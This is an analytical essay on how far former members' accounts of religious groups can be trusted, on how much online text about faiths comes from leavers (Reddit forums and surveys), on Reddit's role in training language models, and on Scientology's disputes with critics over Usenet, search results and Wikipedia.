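### Deprogramming and its effects

The sceptics had in mind people who left after being "deprogrammed". In the 1970s some American parents hired deprogrammers to seize their adult children and argue them out of a new religion, often over several days in a locked room. Bromley identified 397 coercive deprogrammings of Unification Church members between January 1973 and July 1986. The best-known deprogrammer, Ted Patrick, liked to finish by having the young person sign a denunciation of the group and repeat it at a press conference.

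In March 1975 Patrick and his associates worked on Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee, in a Toronto hotel. After three nights she signed a prepared statement saying that the movement's leaders had controlled her mind so completely that she would have killed her parents if they had ordered it. In December she went back to the Hare Krishnas, and soon afterwards told reporters that she had signed the statement under duress and had never believed it.

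The statement also asked the authorities to remove her by force if she ever returned, whatever she said at the time, because she would not be acting freely, so nothing she said as a devotee could count against it. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, criticised this kind of reasoning, which assumes that hostile leavers always tell the truth and current converts are always insincere or deluded. Her retraction is also open to question, since she was a member again when she made it. But it is hard to give much weight to a statement that other people drafted and she signed after three nights of pressure.

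Trudy Solomon surveyed former Unification Church members, and James R. Lewis surveyed people who had left a range of groups. Both found that those who had gone through deprogramming or had close contact with anti-cult organisations were more hostile to their old group and more likely to say it had brainwashed them. Stuart Wright studied people who had left such groups voluntarily and found that most did not feel duped and many thought they were wiser for the experience.

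These findings could mean that anti-cult groups taught leavers what to say, or simply that people whom a group had treated badly were more likely to seek help from its opponents. A survey carried out after everyone has left can hardly separate the two explanations. The people deprogrammers seized also probably differed from voluntary leavers from the start, because they were still committed, whereas most voluntary leavers had been losing interest for some time. All three researchers measured attitudes, and former members who disagree about whether a church ruined their lives or taught them a lot may still agree about facts such as how many hours they worked.

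In a 2009 study of 101 former members of various groups, Carmen Almendros and three other Spanish psychologists found that people who had left by themselves described about as much psychological abuse as those who had left after counselling or against their will. Contact with a cult-awareness association made no significant difference either. Kent and Swanson think this undercuts the earlier research, but it does so only in part, because everyone in the sample already regarded their former group as abusive. The study therefore left out the contented leavers whom Wright had found. It suggests that among people who feel abused, anti-cult contact adds little to the abuse they report, but it cannot show how many leavers feel abused.

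### Consistent and correct

Researchers call an account reliable if the person gives the same answer each time, and valid if the answer is right. Suppose a former Jehovah's Witness tells an interviewer that she used to preach for 60 hours a month, and says 60 again five years later. Witnesses used to report their hours on monthly slips. If hers average 35 hours, her account is reliable but not valid.

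Agreement between several people is another form of reliability, and it can mislead in the same way. Ten former members who have spent years in one support group may all give the same figure because they have heard one another say it, and ten current members may agree because they sat through the same talk on how to answer reporters.

In a 1996 conference paper, Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who tried to make brainwashing testable, compared accounts by leavers and believers and found them about equally reliable. Langone called the comparison the first attempt to discover how far "atrocity tales" were based on fact. Zablocki's finding removes one reason for preferring believers' accounts to leavers', but both could be consistently wrong. To test whether the accounts are true, researchers have to compare them with independent evidence, such as a letter written at the time or a confession.

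### Leavers and members in an English court

In 1995 an English judge, Lord Justice Ward, decided a custody case involving The Family, formerly the Children of God, a group founded by David Berg in the late 1960s. A grandmother wanted to take her grandchild away from her daughter, who belonged to the group. Ward knew that anti-cult organisations had helped the grandmother collect evidence, and he worried that witnesses were presenting one another's stories as their own.

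Kent and Swanson test the sceptics' predictions against the judge's ruling, which contradicts them for most of the former members. Berg's granddaughter, known as MB, had a psychiatric history and close ties to people who wanted to destroy The Family. When she described an exorcism the group had performed on her, the judge began to think that it could not all be true. He later read what appeared to be the group's own transcript and found she had understated what happened. When lawyers gave her the chance to accuse one of the leaders of misconduct towards her, she said he had done nothing of the kind.

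Another witness, KJ, was openly campaigning against The Family. The judge believed her because she gave a lot of detail, passed up chances to make her account more damaging, and praised a current member when she thought it was deserved. He also said that she painted the picture as black as she could, but that it was still black after he allowed for this. Kent and Swanson write that she did not embellish at all, which is a stronger claim than the judge made.

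The judge was more critical of two other witnesses, MP and RD. The judge thought that MP was determined to make the group look as perverted as possible, and that RD sometimes slipped into "unconvincing histrionics", although later events confirmed much of what RD said. Kent and Swanson mistakenly describe RD as a current member of The Family. RD testified for the grandmother, so the mistake makes her witnesses look more credible than the judge found them.

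Current members' accounts proved much less reliable. In a video for an Australian court, one boy said how happy he was in The Family, though he wanted to leave and did not dare tell the adults in charge. Another boy had undergone "silence restriction", a punishment that forbade a child to speak, but sat silent when somebody asked a roomful of children whether they had heard of it. A senior member swore that the group had never forced women to make sexual videos for Berg, and The Family denied encouraging them to until the grandmother's lawyers produced the tapes. The group's publication *Deceivers Yet True* taught that members could lie to protect its work. The judge found a widespread tendency to be "economical with the truth".

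Not all of the witnesses were lying in the ordinary sense. One woman who had looked after teenagers in the group was evasive for much of her testimony, but the judge thought her an essentially sincere person who could not believe that her well-meant actions had done harm.

The judge believed what former members said about the group's past but still ruled against the grandmother. The Independent's *Family behind closed doors* reported that he allowed the mother to raise the child in the group. He thought the group had probably become more open over the previous four years. Someone who left a movement in 1985 may describe it accurately as it was then without knowing what it was like ten years later.

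Kent and Swanson's other case is the Gentle Wind Project, a small group in Maine that sold "healing instruments" for emotional problems. Jim Bergin and Judy Garvey left after 17 years and wrote online that the group had never carried out the scientific tests it claimed to have done, and that its leaders misused money and manipulated members. The leaders sued them, and one suggested in testimony that Garvey had schizophrenia. In 2006 the leaders settled with the state's attorney general. In the consent decree, a court order that both sides had agreed to, the court found that the leaders had wrongly presented the instruments as scientifically proven, and that the group had lent charitable funds to an officer's brother. One leader later said she had signed because she was exhausted and short of money. Even so, the settlement supports the couple's claims about the tests and the money, but leaves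 open their claim of manipulation, which is much harder to prove.

These two cases refute the rule that apostates are never credible. They cannot show how often apostates are right, because Kent and Swanson chose them rather than drawing them from a list of all such trials. Kent is also a party to this dispute, since much of his research uses former members' accounts. In 1993 Lewis wrote to the editors of a forthcoming volume to object to one of Kent's articles on those grounds.

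### Jehovah's Witnesses before the Royal Commission

Two decades after the English case, Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse tested testimony about Jehovah's Witnesses in much the same way. Its *Report of Case Study No. 29* (2016) followed public hearings in Sydney in 2015. The commissioners heard from two women who had been sexually abused as minors, twelve elders and officials, and an expert hired by the organisation. They also obtained about 5,000 documents by summons. They required more persuasive evidence to accept more serious allegations.

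One of the women, BCG, had left the religion. She said that in 1989 she and her mother told three elders in Queensland that her father had abused her younger sisters as well as her. None of the three could remember hearing about the sisters, but one had taken 23 pages of notes at the time, which recorded the mother's report that her husband had abused two younger children. The Royal Commission accepted BCG's account. Her father had also confessed to the elders, during an appeal against his expulsion, that he had abused her. A court convicted him in 2004, some years after she went to the police.

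BCG also said an elder had warned her that she would be expelled if she reported her father. The elder could not recall the conversation and did not accept that he might have said this. No document settled the question, and the commissioners believed her because the remark fitted the way the elders had handled her case. They may well have been right, but a finding based on one witness and a general pattern is weaker than one confirmed by an opponent's notes.

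The other woman, BCB, was still a Jehovah's Witness, although she had stopped going to meetings. Her abuser, an elder, denied any deliberate wrongdoing, but the two men who investigated her complaint believed her. Under the organisation's rules, the elders could not discipline him without a confession or a second witness. They recommended that he step down. In a letter of February 1992 they also praised his humility and suggested that he could become an elder again "once this has died down". One of them admitted at the hearing that his main concern had probably not been to protect children.

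BCB's case is as damaging to the organisation as BCG's, and all the evidence for it came from people inside the organisation. Someone who read only former members' accounts, or only the organisation's own publications, would miss her. The elders were also sometimes good witnesses, most convincingly when they admitted things that embarrassed them. Their evidence was least convincing where they conveniently could not remember.

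Senior officials' accounts of policy were useful but not always sufficient. They said that people who report abuse no longer have to face the accused, but the current elders' handbook still appeared to require it. A member of the Governing Body, the small group of men who lead the religion, said it would be presumptuous for them to call themselves God's only spokesmen. The Royal Commission thought this was hard to reconcile with the religion's literature, which presents the Governing Body as the channel through which God makes his will known.

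The files covered allegations against 1,006 people since 1950, and 579 of them had confessed. The commissioners found no evidence that the organisation had reported any of them to the police. Police had dealt with some, however, and the files mentioned 161 convictions. The Watchtower Bible and Tract Society of Australia (2015), the Witnesses' legal body there, denied any cover-up and said the files proved how actively Witnesses had investigated abuse for 65 years. It also argued that abuse inside families was not institutional abuse, and that adult victims had a right to decide whether to go to the police. The Royal Commission replied that it was examining the organisation's response to the abuse, and that such a right does not protect a victim who is still a child.

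A contributor to Bitter Winter, a religious-liberty magazine that CESNUR publishes, complains that news reports presented the 1,006 as proven offenders whom the organisation had hidden. The criticism is fair, because 1,006 is the number of people accused, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 579 confessions. Nobody can calculate from these files how common abuse is among Witnesses, or whether it is more common than elsewhere. That would require the number of people who passed through the congregations in 65 years, the number of unreported cases, and comparable figures for other Australians.

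### Accounts that failed

The sceptics' case would be stronger if they could cite genuine former members whose main claims an investigation had disproved. Kent and Swanson acknowledge that court decisions of this kind may exist but give no examples. The clearest frauds are by people who were never members. Monk is one example. Another is Mike Warnke, an American Christian comedian who claimed in a 1972 bestseller to have been the high priest of a large Satanic group in California. Twenty years later, two reporters for an evangelical magazine tracked down people who had known him at the time and found that the story did not fit his life.

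More often, a genuine former member is right about an event and wrong about why it happened. Ann-Eliza Young, who had been one of the wives of the Latter-day Saint leader Brigham Young, published a hostile memoir called *Wife No. 19* in 1875. Sociologists cited it a century later as a typical atrocity tale, but much of it has held up. She blamed her former husband for the disaster of 1856, when poor migrants crossed the plains to Utah pulling handcarts and at least 220 of them died. A modern book on the disaster also blames him.

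She also wrote about the Mountain Meadows massacre of 1857, in which Latter-day Saint militiamen and Native American allies killed about 120 migrants. She attributed it to the Danites, a secret band that historians say existed for about five months in 1838. At least one of the killers had been a Danite, and other people in Utah also suspected the band. Her account seems to combine a real crime with a rumour about who committed it.

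### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a former Jehovah's Witness says that her sister has not called her in ten years, that the religion requires this, that its leaders want to frighten doubters into staying, and that the same thing happens to everyone who leaves. These are separate claims, and her word is better evidence for some than for others.

The former member is an excellent witness to the silence because it happened to her, she can give dates, and her sister could contradict her. Former members are especially valuable witnesses to events that a group has reason to hide. The English judge looked for detail and restraint, and a reader can do the same. Whether she saw an event herself matters more than her anger. Her sister is an equally good witness to the phone calls, but may not feel free to talk about them.

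The best evidence for the rule on shunning is the organisation's own literature, including the handbooks it gives only to elders. A former elder can explain how he and his colleagues applied the rule, and may know of unwritten customs. The date a member left matters too, because somebody who left in 2010 would have learnt the rule as it stood before the changes of 2024. The Royal Commission criticised the shunning of people who wish to leave, which supports former members' accounts on the main point.

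She is mostly guessing about the leaders' motives, unless she heard them discuss the policy or has seen their letters. Like the woman from The Family who had looked after teenagers, her sister may be sincere when she says that she is obeying the Bible and hopes to bring her back. That would be good evidence of the sister's motive, but it would not show that the policy has no other purpose or does no harm.

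Neither sister can know from her own experience what usually happens. People who leave and stay on good terms with their families have little reason to write about it, and those who post in online groups for former members may be even less typical. Members whose relatives have left quietly may not notice how others live. Expert evidence persuaded the English judge that most people who had left The Family looked back "more in sorrow than in anger", which he could not have concluded from the witnesses in front of him. To find out how often Witness families cut off contact, researchers would have to start with a list of members, as Barker did with her workshop guests, and follow those who leave and those who stay.

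## How much online text about a faith comes from people who left it?

Nobody has published figures on how much of the online text about any of the five faiths comes from former members. Researchers and journalists have instead counted forums, subscribers and posts, mostly those of former Latter-day Saints. Their counts suggest that a fairly small group of former members writes a great deal, and survey data suggest that this group differs from most people who leave.

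### The size of the forums

Many former members write on Reddit, a website of separate forums where people post under pseudonyms. The forum for former Latter-day Saints, r/exmormon, opened in June 2009. *The Broken Shelves* (Wright, 2021), a master's thesis in religious studies, gives it 7,071 subscribers in October 2012 and 194,467 in April 2021. RealClearReligion's *Reddit's Sizable Ex-Mormon Community* (2016) reported 33,000 and said the forum was far larger than those of other ex-religious groups, although Latter-day Saints made up only 1.6 per cent of Americans. In July 2021, Ryan Burge, who studies religion in America, gave a figure of about 200,000 users in Religion News Service's *The high cost of becoming a none for American Muslims*. The total later passed 300,000.

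The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) counted 17,887,212 members at the end of 2025, so 300,000 subscribers would equal less than 2 per cent of its membership. The two totals overlap, since the church still counts many people who no longer attend, and not all the subscribers have left. Wright found that the subscribers included believers with doubts, unbelievers who still go to church, relatives of members and curious outsiders.

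Subscriber totals are a poor measure of how much people write. By Wright's figures, users of r/exmormon added an average of 263 posts and more than 2,000 comments a day in spring 2021. At that rate, they would write at least 730,000 comments a year. If a comment averages 40 words, which is only a guess, the comments alone come to about 29 million words a year, or roughly a hundred times the length of the Book of Mormon.

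There is less data on the other faiths. In *Exit Stories*, Phadke (2025) found 114 subreddits for people leaving religions, with a total of 1,156,613 posts by the end of 2023. They include r/exjw, for former Jehovah's Witnesses, and r/exscientology, but Phadke published only the combined total. Phadke lists r/exmormon among the biggest, along with r/exchristian and r/exmuslim, though Christians outnumber Latter-day Saints by more than a hundred to one, and Muslims outnumber them by a similar ratio.

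A fair comparison of leavers' forums with members' forums, such as r/latterdaysaints, requires counts from the same date. These are publicly available for January 2025 in RaiderBDev's *Reddit subreddits metadata, rules and wikis 2025-01*, which includes descriptions and subscriber counts for about 22 million subreddits. Reddit has since replaced the public subscriber totals with weekly numbers of visitors and contributions, according to *Reddit is dropping subscriber counts on subreddits*. The number of contributions is a better measure of how much text a forum produces, since subscribers who never post add none.

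### Why leavers write

Someone who leaves a strict religion often loses the people they would normally talk to. Raquel Guerra grew up in La Luz del Mundo, a Pentecostal movement based in Mexico, and for years she feared thunderstorms because she thought they were the end of the world. She knew nobody who understood this. In June 2019, police in California arrested the movement's leader on sex charges, and while looking for news of the arrest Guerra found a subreddit for former members. It had about 1,400 subscribers, while the movement claims five million members, according to Religion News Service's *How Reddit is helping ex-La Luz del Mundo members cope with life*.

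Guerra noticed that believers dismissed the forum's anonymous stories as fake, so she began talking to reporters under her own name. Her experience can now reach readers and language models through both forum posts and news stories.

Some people on that forum still attend services for their families' sake, and users in one discussion shared tips for faking receiving the Holy Spirit. Former Jehovah's Witnesses call people in this position PIMO, short for "physically in, mentally out". People who are PIMO have good reason to write anonymously, and they have nowhere else to say what they think.

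Believers can talk to one another at church, and some religions tell them to avoid ex-members. In July 2011 *The Watchtower*, the main magazine of Jehovah's Witnesses, compared apostates to carriers of a deadly contagious disease and said that Witnesses do not look at apostates' websites or comment on their blogs. A Witness who defended the faith on r/exjw would be going against this advice. The forums can also be unwelcoming to believers. The La Luz del Mundo subreddit bars "argumentative apologists", which makes sense for a support group but leaves its readers with few replies from believers.

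Latter-day Saint leaders have taken almost the opposite approach. In 2007 the apostle M. Russell Ballard urged graduating students to join online conversations about the church, such as by starting a blog. Yet r/exmormon grew much larger in the following years, so a ban on debate cannot fully explain the size of such forums.

Believers write a lot too, but a count of forum posts alone would miss most of it, which appears in official magazines, lesson manuals, blogs and books. *Jehovah's Witnesses*, an academic introduction by practising Witnesses, describes the religion from the inside but disclaims any official status. FairMormon, a group that defends the Latter-day Saint church, opened its own forum for members with doubts. Religion News Service announced it as a safe place to explore questions, and its stated purpose was to support people who wanted to stay.

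### Riess's comparison

Jana Riess, a writer and researcher on Latter-day Saints, argued on social media with a woman who said that most people who leave the church do so after reading the CES Letter. The letter is an 83-page list of objections to the church's history and doctrine that a former member, Jeremy Runnells, wrote in 2013. Riess replied that such people are a minority. In the Next Mormons survey, a national study she ran with the political scientist Benjamin Knoll, the median age at leaving was only 19. The woman was unconvinced, because person after person in her Facebook groups had said they left after reading the letter.

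Riess and Knoll then wanted to interview former members for a book, so Riess asked people to share an online form, which drew 1,499 volunteers, mostly through social media. In Religion News Service's *This is your brain on Mormon Facebook*, she compared them with 540 former members in the Next Mormons survey and 225 in a 2014 Pew Research Center survey.

| | Volunteers from social media | National samples of former members |
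|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 83% (Next Mormons), 81% (Pew) |
| Have at least a college degree | 70% | 21% (Pew) |
| Believe in God | 18% | about two-thirds (Next Mormons), 71% (Pew) |
| Served a mission | 45% | 13% |
| Received the temple endowment, a rite for committed adults | 81.5% | 40% |
| Were over 25 when they left | about four-fifths | about one-fifth |

Among the volunteers, 32 per cent were agnostics and 22 per cent atheists. Seven in ten had been born to parents whose marriage was sealed in a temple, and more than nine in ten had been "very active" in the church. Only one in ten was a convert. The national samples contain far more people who left in their teens or early twenties, and also converts who dropped out within a year or two.

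Part of the gap may come from the form, since volunteering for an interview probably appeals most to people with a long story to tell. The ordinary member of an ex-Mormon Facebook group may therefore be less unusual than these 1,499 people. But the people who post most in such groups probably have long stories too.

Riess argued that the minority should not be discounted and, if anything, matter more because they had once been fully committed. To receive the endowment, they would have had to pay tithes and keep the church's health code, all of which they had since given up. She also believed the group was growing, but said it would take years of data to show how fast. Many former members disliked what her survey implied about them. In a July 2019 column, listed on Religion News Service's *ex-Mormon Reddit* page, she wrote that they had resisted her findings more than orthodox believers had.

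If a model's training data about leaving the church came mainly from people like these volunteers, it would include a lot about Joseph Smith's marriages and very little about people who drifted away, such as a nineteen-year-old who moved to college and stopped attending. The comparison doesn't show that the volunteers are wrong about the church's history, and they may well know it better than the average member does.

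### What people post

Wright read 702 accounts posted on r/exmormon between 2015 and 2020 in reply to questions such as "what broke your shelf?" The shelf metaphor comes from Camilla Kimball, the wife of a church president, who used to put troubling religious questions "on the shelf" and return to them later. Forum users say a shelf breaks when it holds too many of these questions.

The accounts contained 382 complaints about the church as an institution, mostly about its top leaders, and 275 about Joseph Smith, just over half of them about his polygamy. Wright reports these as 54 and 39 per cent of the accounts. Both percentages may be a little high, because each combines two subtotals, and an account included in both would count twice. Posters most often blamed the church's history from 2015 to 2017, and the current leadership, which had begun changing long-standing policies, from 2018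 to 2020. A copy of the forum made in 2017 would therefore give a different impression of why people leave than one made in 2020.

The forum also influences the accounts. Some posters said that what they had read there or on similar sites helped to "break their shelf". Runnells had posted a draft of the CES Letter on Reddit and Facebook for comments, and people later cited the finished letter on r/exmormon as their reason for leaving. Hundreds of accounts that mention the same facts about Joseph Smith are therefore partly evidence that the posters read the same material. The usual question also assumes that the person once believed and then gave way under accumulated doubts, which doesn't fit someone who simply drifted away.

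Jason Echols, one of the forum's pioneers, doesn't fit that pattern. In a 2017 interview for Mormon Stories, *Jason Echols of Reddit /r/exmormon*, he said he had privately decided by 14 or 15 that the church's claims were not objectively true. He served a mission anyway and enjoyed it. Returning to Brigham Young University, which the church owns, put him off because he had to attend services every Sunday. He then gave the church little thought for years. In 2008, the Latter-day Saint campaign for Proposition 8, a ballot measure against same-sex marriage in California, prompted him to start writing about the church online.

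Phadke covered far more stories in less detail. After labelling 4,656 posts by hand, Phadke trained a small language model to recognise posts in which people described leaving something. These posts, together with answers to questions such as "why did you leave?", yielded 96,731 stories about religion. Even if all of them were posts on the 114 religious forums, they would make up only about 8 per cent of the posts there. Most of the others ask for advice, discuss doctrine or say how the writer is getting on. Research on former members' testimony applies to the stories, not to a stranger's joke about the elders or a rumour about head office, but AI models are trained on all of them.

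Phadke used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify twelve possible reasons for leaving in a random sample of 5,000 religious stories, and checked its labels against hand-coded stories. Strict or coercive control was one of the main reasons. About 36 per cent of writers mentioned a moral conflict, and close to 30 per cent mentioned a clash between the religion and their identity, often over sexuality. At least 60 per cent gave more than one reason. By contrast, people who had changed their politics most often mentioned new information or ideas (48 per cent).

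Phadke was the only person to code the stories by hand, and acknowledges that GPT-4o may have missed insiders' terms such as PIMO ("physically in, mentally out") or "the sea org", Scientology's body of full-time staff. The writers were mostly English speakers who had chosen to tell their story on Reddit. The sample pools more than a hundred forums, so it can't show whether control matters more to former Jehovah's Witnesses than to former Catholics. The study also doesn't contradict Wright's emphasis on history, because false history isn't one of Phadke's twelve reasons. A complaint that the church lied about its past would have to go under something like moral conflict or exposure to contradictory information.

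### Reddit as training data

Language models were first trained on pages that Reddit users linked to rather than on their conversations. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI gathered about eight million web pages from Reddit links with a score of at least three. People on r/exmormon could therefore influence the training text by voting, since a few votes for a link to a critic's essay might be enough to include the essay. OpenAI used a larger collection of the same type for GPT-3 in 2020. It made up about 4 per cent of the available text but 22 per cent of the text used in training, because OpenAI thought it was of good quality and repeated it more often.

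Other developers used the Reddit conversations themselves. The Allen Institute for AI included Reddit threads in Dolma, an open corpus released in 2023, where they made up roughly 3 per cent of the text. *OKReddit*, by KaraKaraWitch, is a 6.5-tebibyte filtered collection of Reddit posts and comments from 2005 to 2023, with an estimated 600 million entries. Collections like these mostly come from Pushshift, a project that copied Reddit's public posts for researchers and was also Phadke's main source.

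Reddit cut off Pushshift on 1 May 2023 and began charging heavy users for access that June, according to the volunteer archivists of Archive Team. It then started selling the same material to AI companies. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay about $60 million a year. 404 Media mocked the deal after Google's AI search results repeated a Reddit user's old joke about putting glue in pizza sauce. OpenAI signed its own agreement in May 2024. Reddit told investors that year that its first licences were worth $203 million in total and would last two to three years, so each has by now expired, been renewed or come close to its end date.

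Companies that use Reddit posts without a licence risk a lawsuit. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had collected posts without permission, and sued the AI search company Perplexity in October. Copying has continued, and archives of Reddit posts and comments up to December 2025 are freely available. Neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed how much of its current models' training text comes from Reddit or from any one subreddit.

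### How to count the share

Researchers could produce the missing count for an open corpus, because such corpora usually record the web address or subreddit each text came from. They would first have to find every text about, say, Jehovah's Witnesses. People on r/exjw often write only "the organisation" or "the elders", so the researchers would do better to include that whole forum and search for the name elsewhere. They would then remove duplicates and sort the texts by who wrote them. The web address is enough to identify texts from the organisation's own website. For blogs, news sites and general forums, they would have to label a random sample by hand, train a classifier on those labels and report how often it errs.

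Researchers measuring this share should count words rather than pages, since a court judgment may be a thousand times as long as a comment. They would also need to know how often the developer repeated each text in training. Suppose a corpus contains 60 million words about a religion from its official website, 40 million from a forum for former members and 100 million from news and other sources. The forum's share is 20 per cent. If the developer discards half the forum's text as poorly written and uses the news and other sources twice, the forum supplies 20 million of the 280 million words used in training, or about 7 per cent.

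Deleted posts complicate the count. In *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle (2023) found that users of three popular advice forums delete roughly half of what they post, mostly within a week. Former members who fear that relatives will recognise them may delete even more. An archive that copied posts within minutes would include deleted stories that a copy made a year later would miss, so the two would give different shares of ex-member text for the same forum.

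## How did Scientology and its critics shape the online record?

Former Scientologists and other critics were writing about the church online in the early 1990s, before most religions had a website. The church's lawyers tried to remove much of what they posted, and the critics made more copies. Both sides later edited Wikipedia, until its volunteer judges sanctioned people on each side.

### Usenet and the secret scriptures

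The church keeps Scientology's most advanced teachings, the Operating Thetan levels, confidential. Members usually reach them after years of paid auditing. In the third level, Hubbard tells how a galactic ruler named Xenu brought people to Earth 75 million years ago and killed them, and how their spirits still cling to the living. The story became public when lawyers for Lawrence Wollersheim, a former member who had sued the church in 1980, filed the material in a Los Angeles court. In 1993 Steven Fishman, who described himself as an ex-Scientologist, attached long extracts from the levels to a declaration in another case.

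Usenet, a system of text discussion groups older than the web, made such files easy to spread. Scott Goehring, a critic, started the group alt.religion.scientology in July 1991, partly as a joke, using a fake address that misspelt the church leader's name. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, became a regular there. In an opinion that Digital Law Online reproduces, a federal judge called the newsgroup Erlich's new "pulpit".

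In 1994 the church accused Erlich of violating its copyrights and trade secrets. According to *The Church of Scientology vs. Dennis Erlich, Tom Klemesrud and Netcom*, an account on the website of the Dutch critic Karin Spaink, he replied that he was quoting the texts for criticism and satire, and challenged the church to prove it owned them. In December the church's lawyers announced legal action against him and others who had taken part.

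Meanwhile, an unknown person was deleting other people's posts by forging the commands that Usenet writers used to cancel their own messages. In January 1995 a church lawyer sent a command to delete the whole newsgroup. Most administrators ignored it, and it brought the group many new readers. *Scientology v. the Internet*, by Lippard and Jacobsen, is an early history of these events written for the magazine *Skeptic*. The copy used here, an example of how such texts survive, is on the site of Arnaldo Lerma, a former member whom the church also sued.

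On 13 February 1995, church representatives searched Erlich's house and seized hundreds of computer files and discs, as copyright law allowed. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the church was suing Erlich, the internet provider Netcom and the operator of the bulletin board Erlich used, seeking $120,000 for each infringement. Warren McShane, a church official who took part in the search, compared reading the advanced texts too early to driving an 18-wheel truck without lessons. Later that year, officers with court orders entered critics' homes in Virginia and Colorado. They gave the critics' computers and personal records to Scientology officials, according to MediaLawLetter (1995).

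The church had a real legal complaint, since some people were posting entire works. Stanford Fair Use's *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* records that the court issued a preliminary injunction in the Erlich case. The judge held that Netcom was not directly liable for what a subscriber had posted. The EFF's Internet Law Treatise quotes the judge's reasoning that such a rule would make countless other parties liable too. But a provider could still be liable for contributing to an infringement. In the Netherlands, Spaink put extracts from Fishman's file on her website, and an appeal court ruled for her in 2003.

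Copyright protects an author's wording but not the ideas, so a critic could retell the Xenu story with little legal risk. Believers who know the story are not supposed to discuss it. Most of the public text about Scientology's secret doctrine is therefore probably leaked originals and summaries by outsiders or opponents.

### Search results and street protests

The Netcom ruling influenced the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1998. Under this law, a search engine can avoid liability for linking to infringing material if it promptly removes the link when a copyright owner complains. The church could now ask Google to remove links to pages that their publisher would not delete.

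One such publisher was Andreas Heldal-Lund, a Norwegian who ran the critical website Operation Clambake, at xenu.net, from 1996 until his death in 2024. His site sometimes came second in Google's results for "Scientology". In March 2002 the church's lawyers complained that many of its pages infringed copyright, and Google removed the links to them, including the one to the home page. Google restored the home page after protests, but Heldal-Lund would have had to accept the authority of an American court to contest the other removals. Google then began sending complaints to Chilling Effects, a public archive, and telling users when it had removed a result because of a complaint.

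In January 2008 the church tried to remove a leaked video in which the actor Tom Cruise praised Scientology. Users of anonymous message boards, who called themselves Anonymous, saw this as censorship. Some made prank calls, sent all-black faxes to waste ink, and knocked the church's websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In February thousands of people, many in masks, demonstrated outside Scientology buildings around the world.

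Most of these protesters had never belonged to Scientology and knew about it largely from earlier critics' writing. A slogan on a 2008 message board may therefore have come from a former member's Usenet post.

### The Wikipedia case

Chatbots draw on Wikipedia, so a dispute among its editors can reach people who have never heard of alt.religion.scientology. The editors had been arguing about Scientology since at least 2005. Some wanted to call it a cult and others a religion, and editors spent nine months debating whether to call its method of childbirth "silent birth" or "quiet birth".

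In 2007 the programmer Virgil Griffith released WikiScanner, a tool that matched anonymous Wikipedia edits to the organisations whose networks they came from. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* found 170 edits from church computers between 2003 and 2007, many about psychiatry, which Scientologists oppose. Other reporters found that people on the church's network had deleted criticism. Griffith pointed out that the tool identified the network but not the person editing, so it could not show whether the church had ordered the edits.

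The case went to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that editors elect to settle disputes about conduct. It opened on 11 December 2008 and was the fourth case about Scientology in four years, according to *End of Scientology arbitration brings blocks, media coverage* (AGK and Ross, 2009), an article in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost. It lasted longer than any earlier case on the English Wikipedia.

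According to the committee's findings, which HuffPost quoted at length, one group of editors had worked openly from church equipment and had apparently coordinated their edits. Opposing them were well-known critics, apparently using their own names, who had cited material that they or their allies had published. A critic could turn a claim on a personal website into a referenced statement in an encyclopedia this way. Both groups quickly undid each other's changes without keeping anything useful in them, and the committee thought that biographies of living people had suffered most. The committee rules on how editors behave, so it did not decide which statements about Scientology were true.

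On 28 May 2009 ten Wikipedia arbitrators voted to block every internet address that the Church of Scientology or its associates owned or operated. They told administrators to treat these addresses like open proxies, servers that anyone can use to hide where an edit comes from. Individuals could apply for an exemption. The arbitrators had considered blocking the addresses only from articles about Scientology, but administrators would have had to look up the address behind each edit to enforce this. Many people at the church also shared a few addresses that kept changing, which made it hard to tell whether one person was using several accounts.

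The committee approved 31 remedies. It barred 26 editors from the topic and two from the whole site, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2009). In the Los Angeles Times' *Wikipedia bans Scientology writers*, a Wikipedia spokesman said 40 users from both sides were banned, perhaps because he included lesser sanctions.

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee objected to people editing articles about an organisation from that organisation's computers, where it presumed a conflict of interest. Scientologists who had not been sanctioned personally could still edit from home. But many news outlets, including HuffPost and Religion News Service, reported that Wikipedia had banned the Church of Scientology, and the technology writer Evgeny Morozov asked why, in that case, Christians could edit articles about Christianity.

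The church's spokeswoman, Karin Pouw, called the decision routine, denied knowing of any coordinated editing, and welcomed the action against critics. Mark Pack's *Wikipedia bans Church of Scientology* quotes an interview in The Register with a former member of the church's Office of Special Affairs, which handles its legal matters. The former member thought coordination was likely and said the office had previously organised large numbers of online posts, with staff using several identities. The account covers the years before 2000, so it shows at most that the office had done something similar before.

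Some Wikipedia editors complained that the committee had been unfair to the critics. Durova, a longtime editor, wrote that it had relied on old or selective evidence and punished people for things they had stopped doing long before. One sanctioned editor, who used a real name, objected in Wikipedia's archive of arbitration clarification and amendment requests that some of those named had hardly edited for two years. The committee then blanked the evidence pages as a courtesy and left the final decision visible. Wikipedia also asks search engines not to index arbitration pages, so readers are much more likely to see the headline about a ban than the findings about both sides.

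The committee lifted the rule on church addresses on 7 January 2022, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2022). On 1 February it also ended administrators' special powers over Scientology articles, according to *Arbitration/Index/Motions*, Wikipedia's index of arbitration motions. One arbitrator wrote on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* that several subjects "may no longer need" such powers. The committee soon ended them for Transcendental Meditation and, in 2023, for the Indian-born guru Prem Rawat.

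These decisions suggest that the fighting between editors had died down. They are weaker evidence that the articles had become fair, because editors may also stop fighting when one side gives up. Even neutral editors would depend on published sources, and the press usually prefers stories about conflict.

### What the church publishes

In the late 1990s, the church gave members a kit for making personal web pages from a template. Critics suspected that the church wanted to fill search results with favourable pages. The kit also installed a filter that blocked sites critical of the church.

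Today the church's main website presents Hubbard's life, its basic beliefs and its services in more than a dozen languages, and offers free courses and many short films about contented members. Since 2018 the church has also had its own television channel, the Scientology Network. This material shows what the church teaches beginners, but it isn't a reliable source for how many people take the courses, what they end up paying, or how many leave dissatisfied. It also largely omits the confidential levels, for the reason McShane gave.

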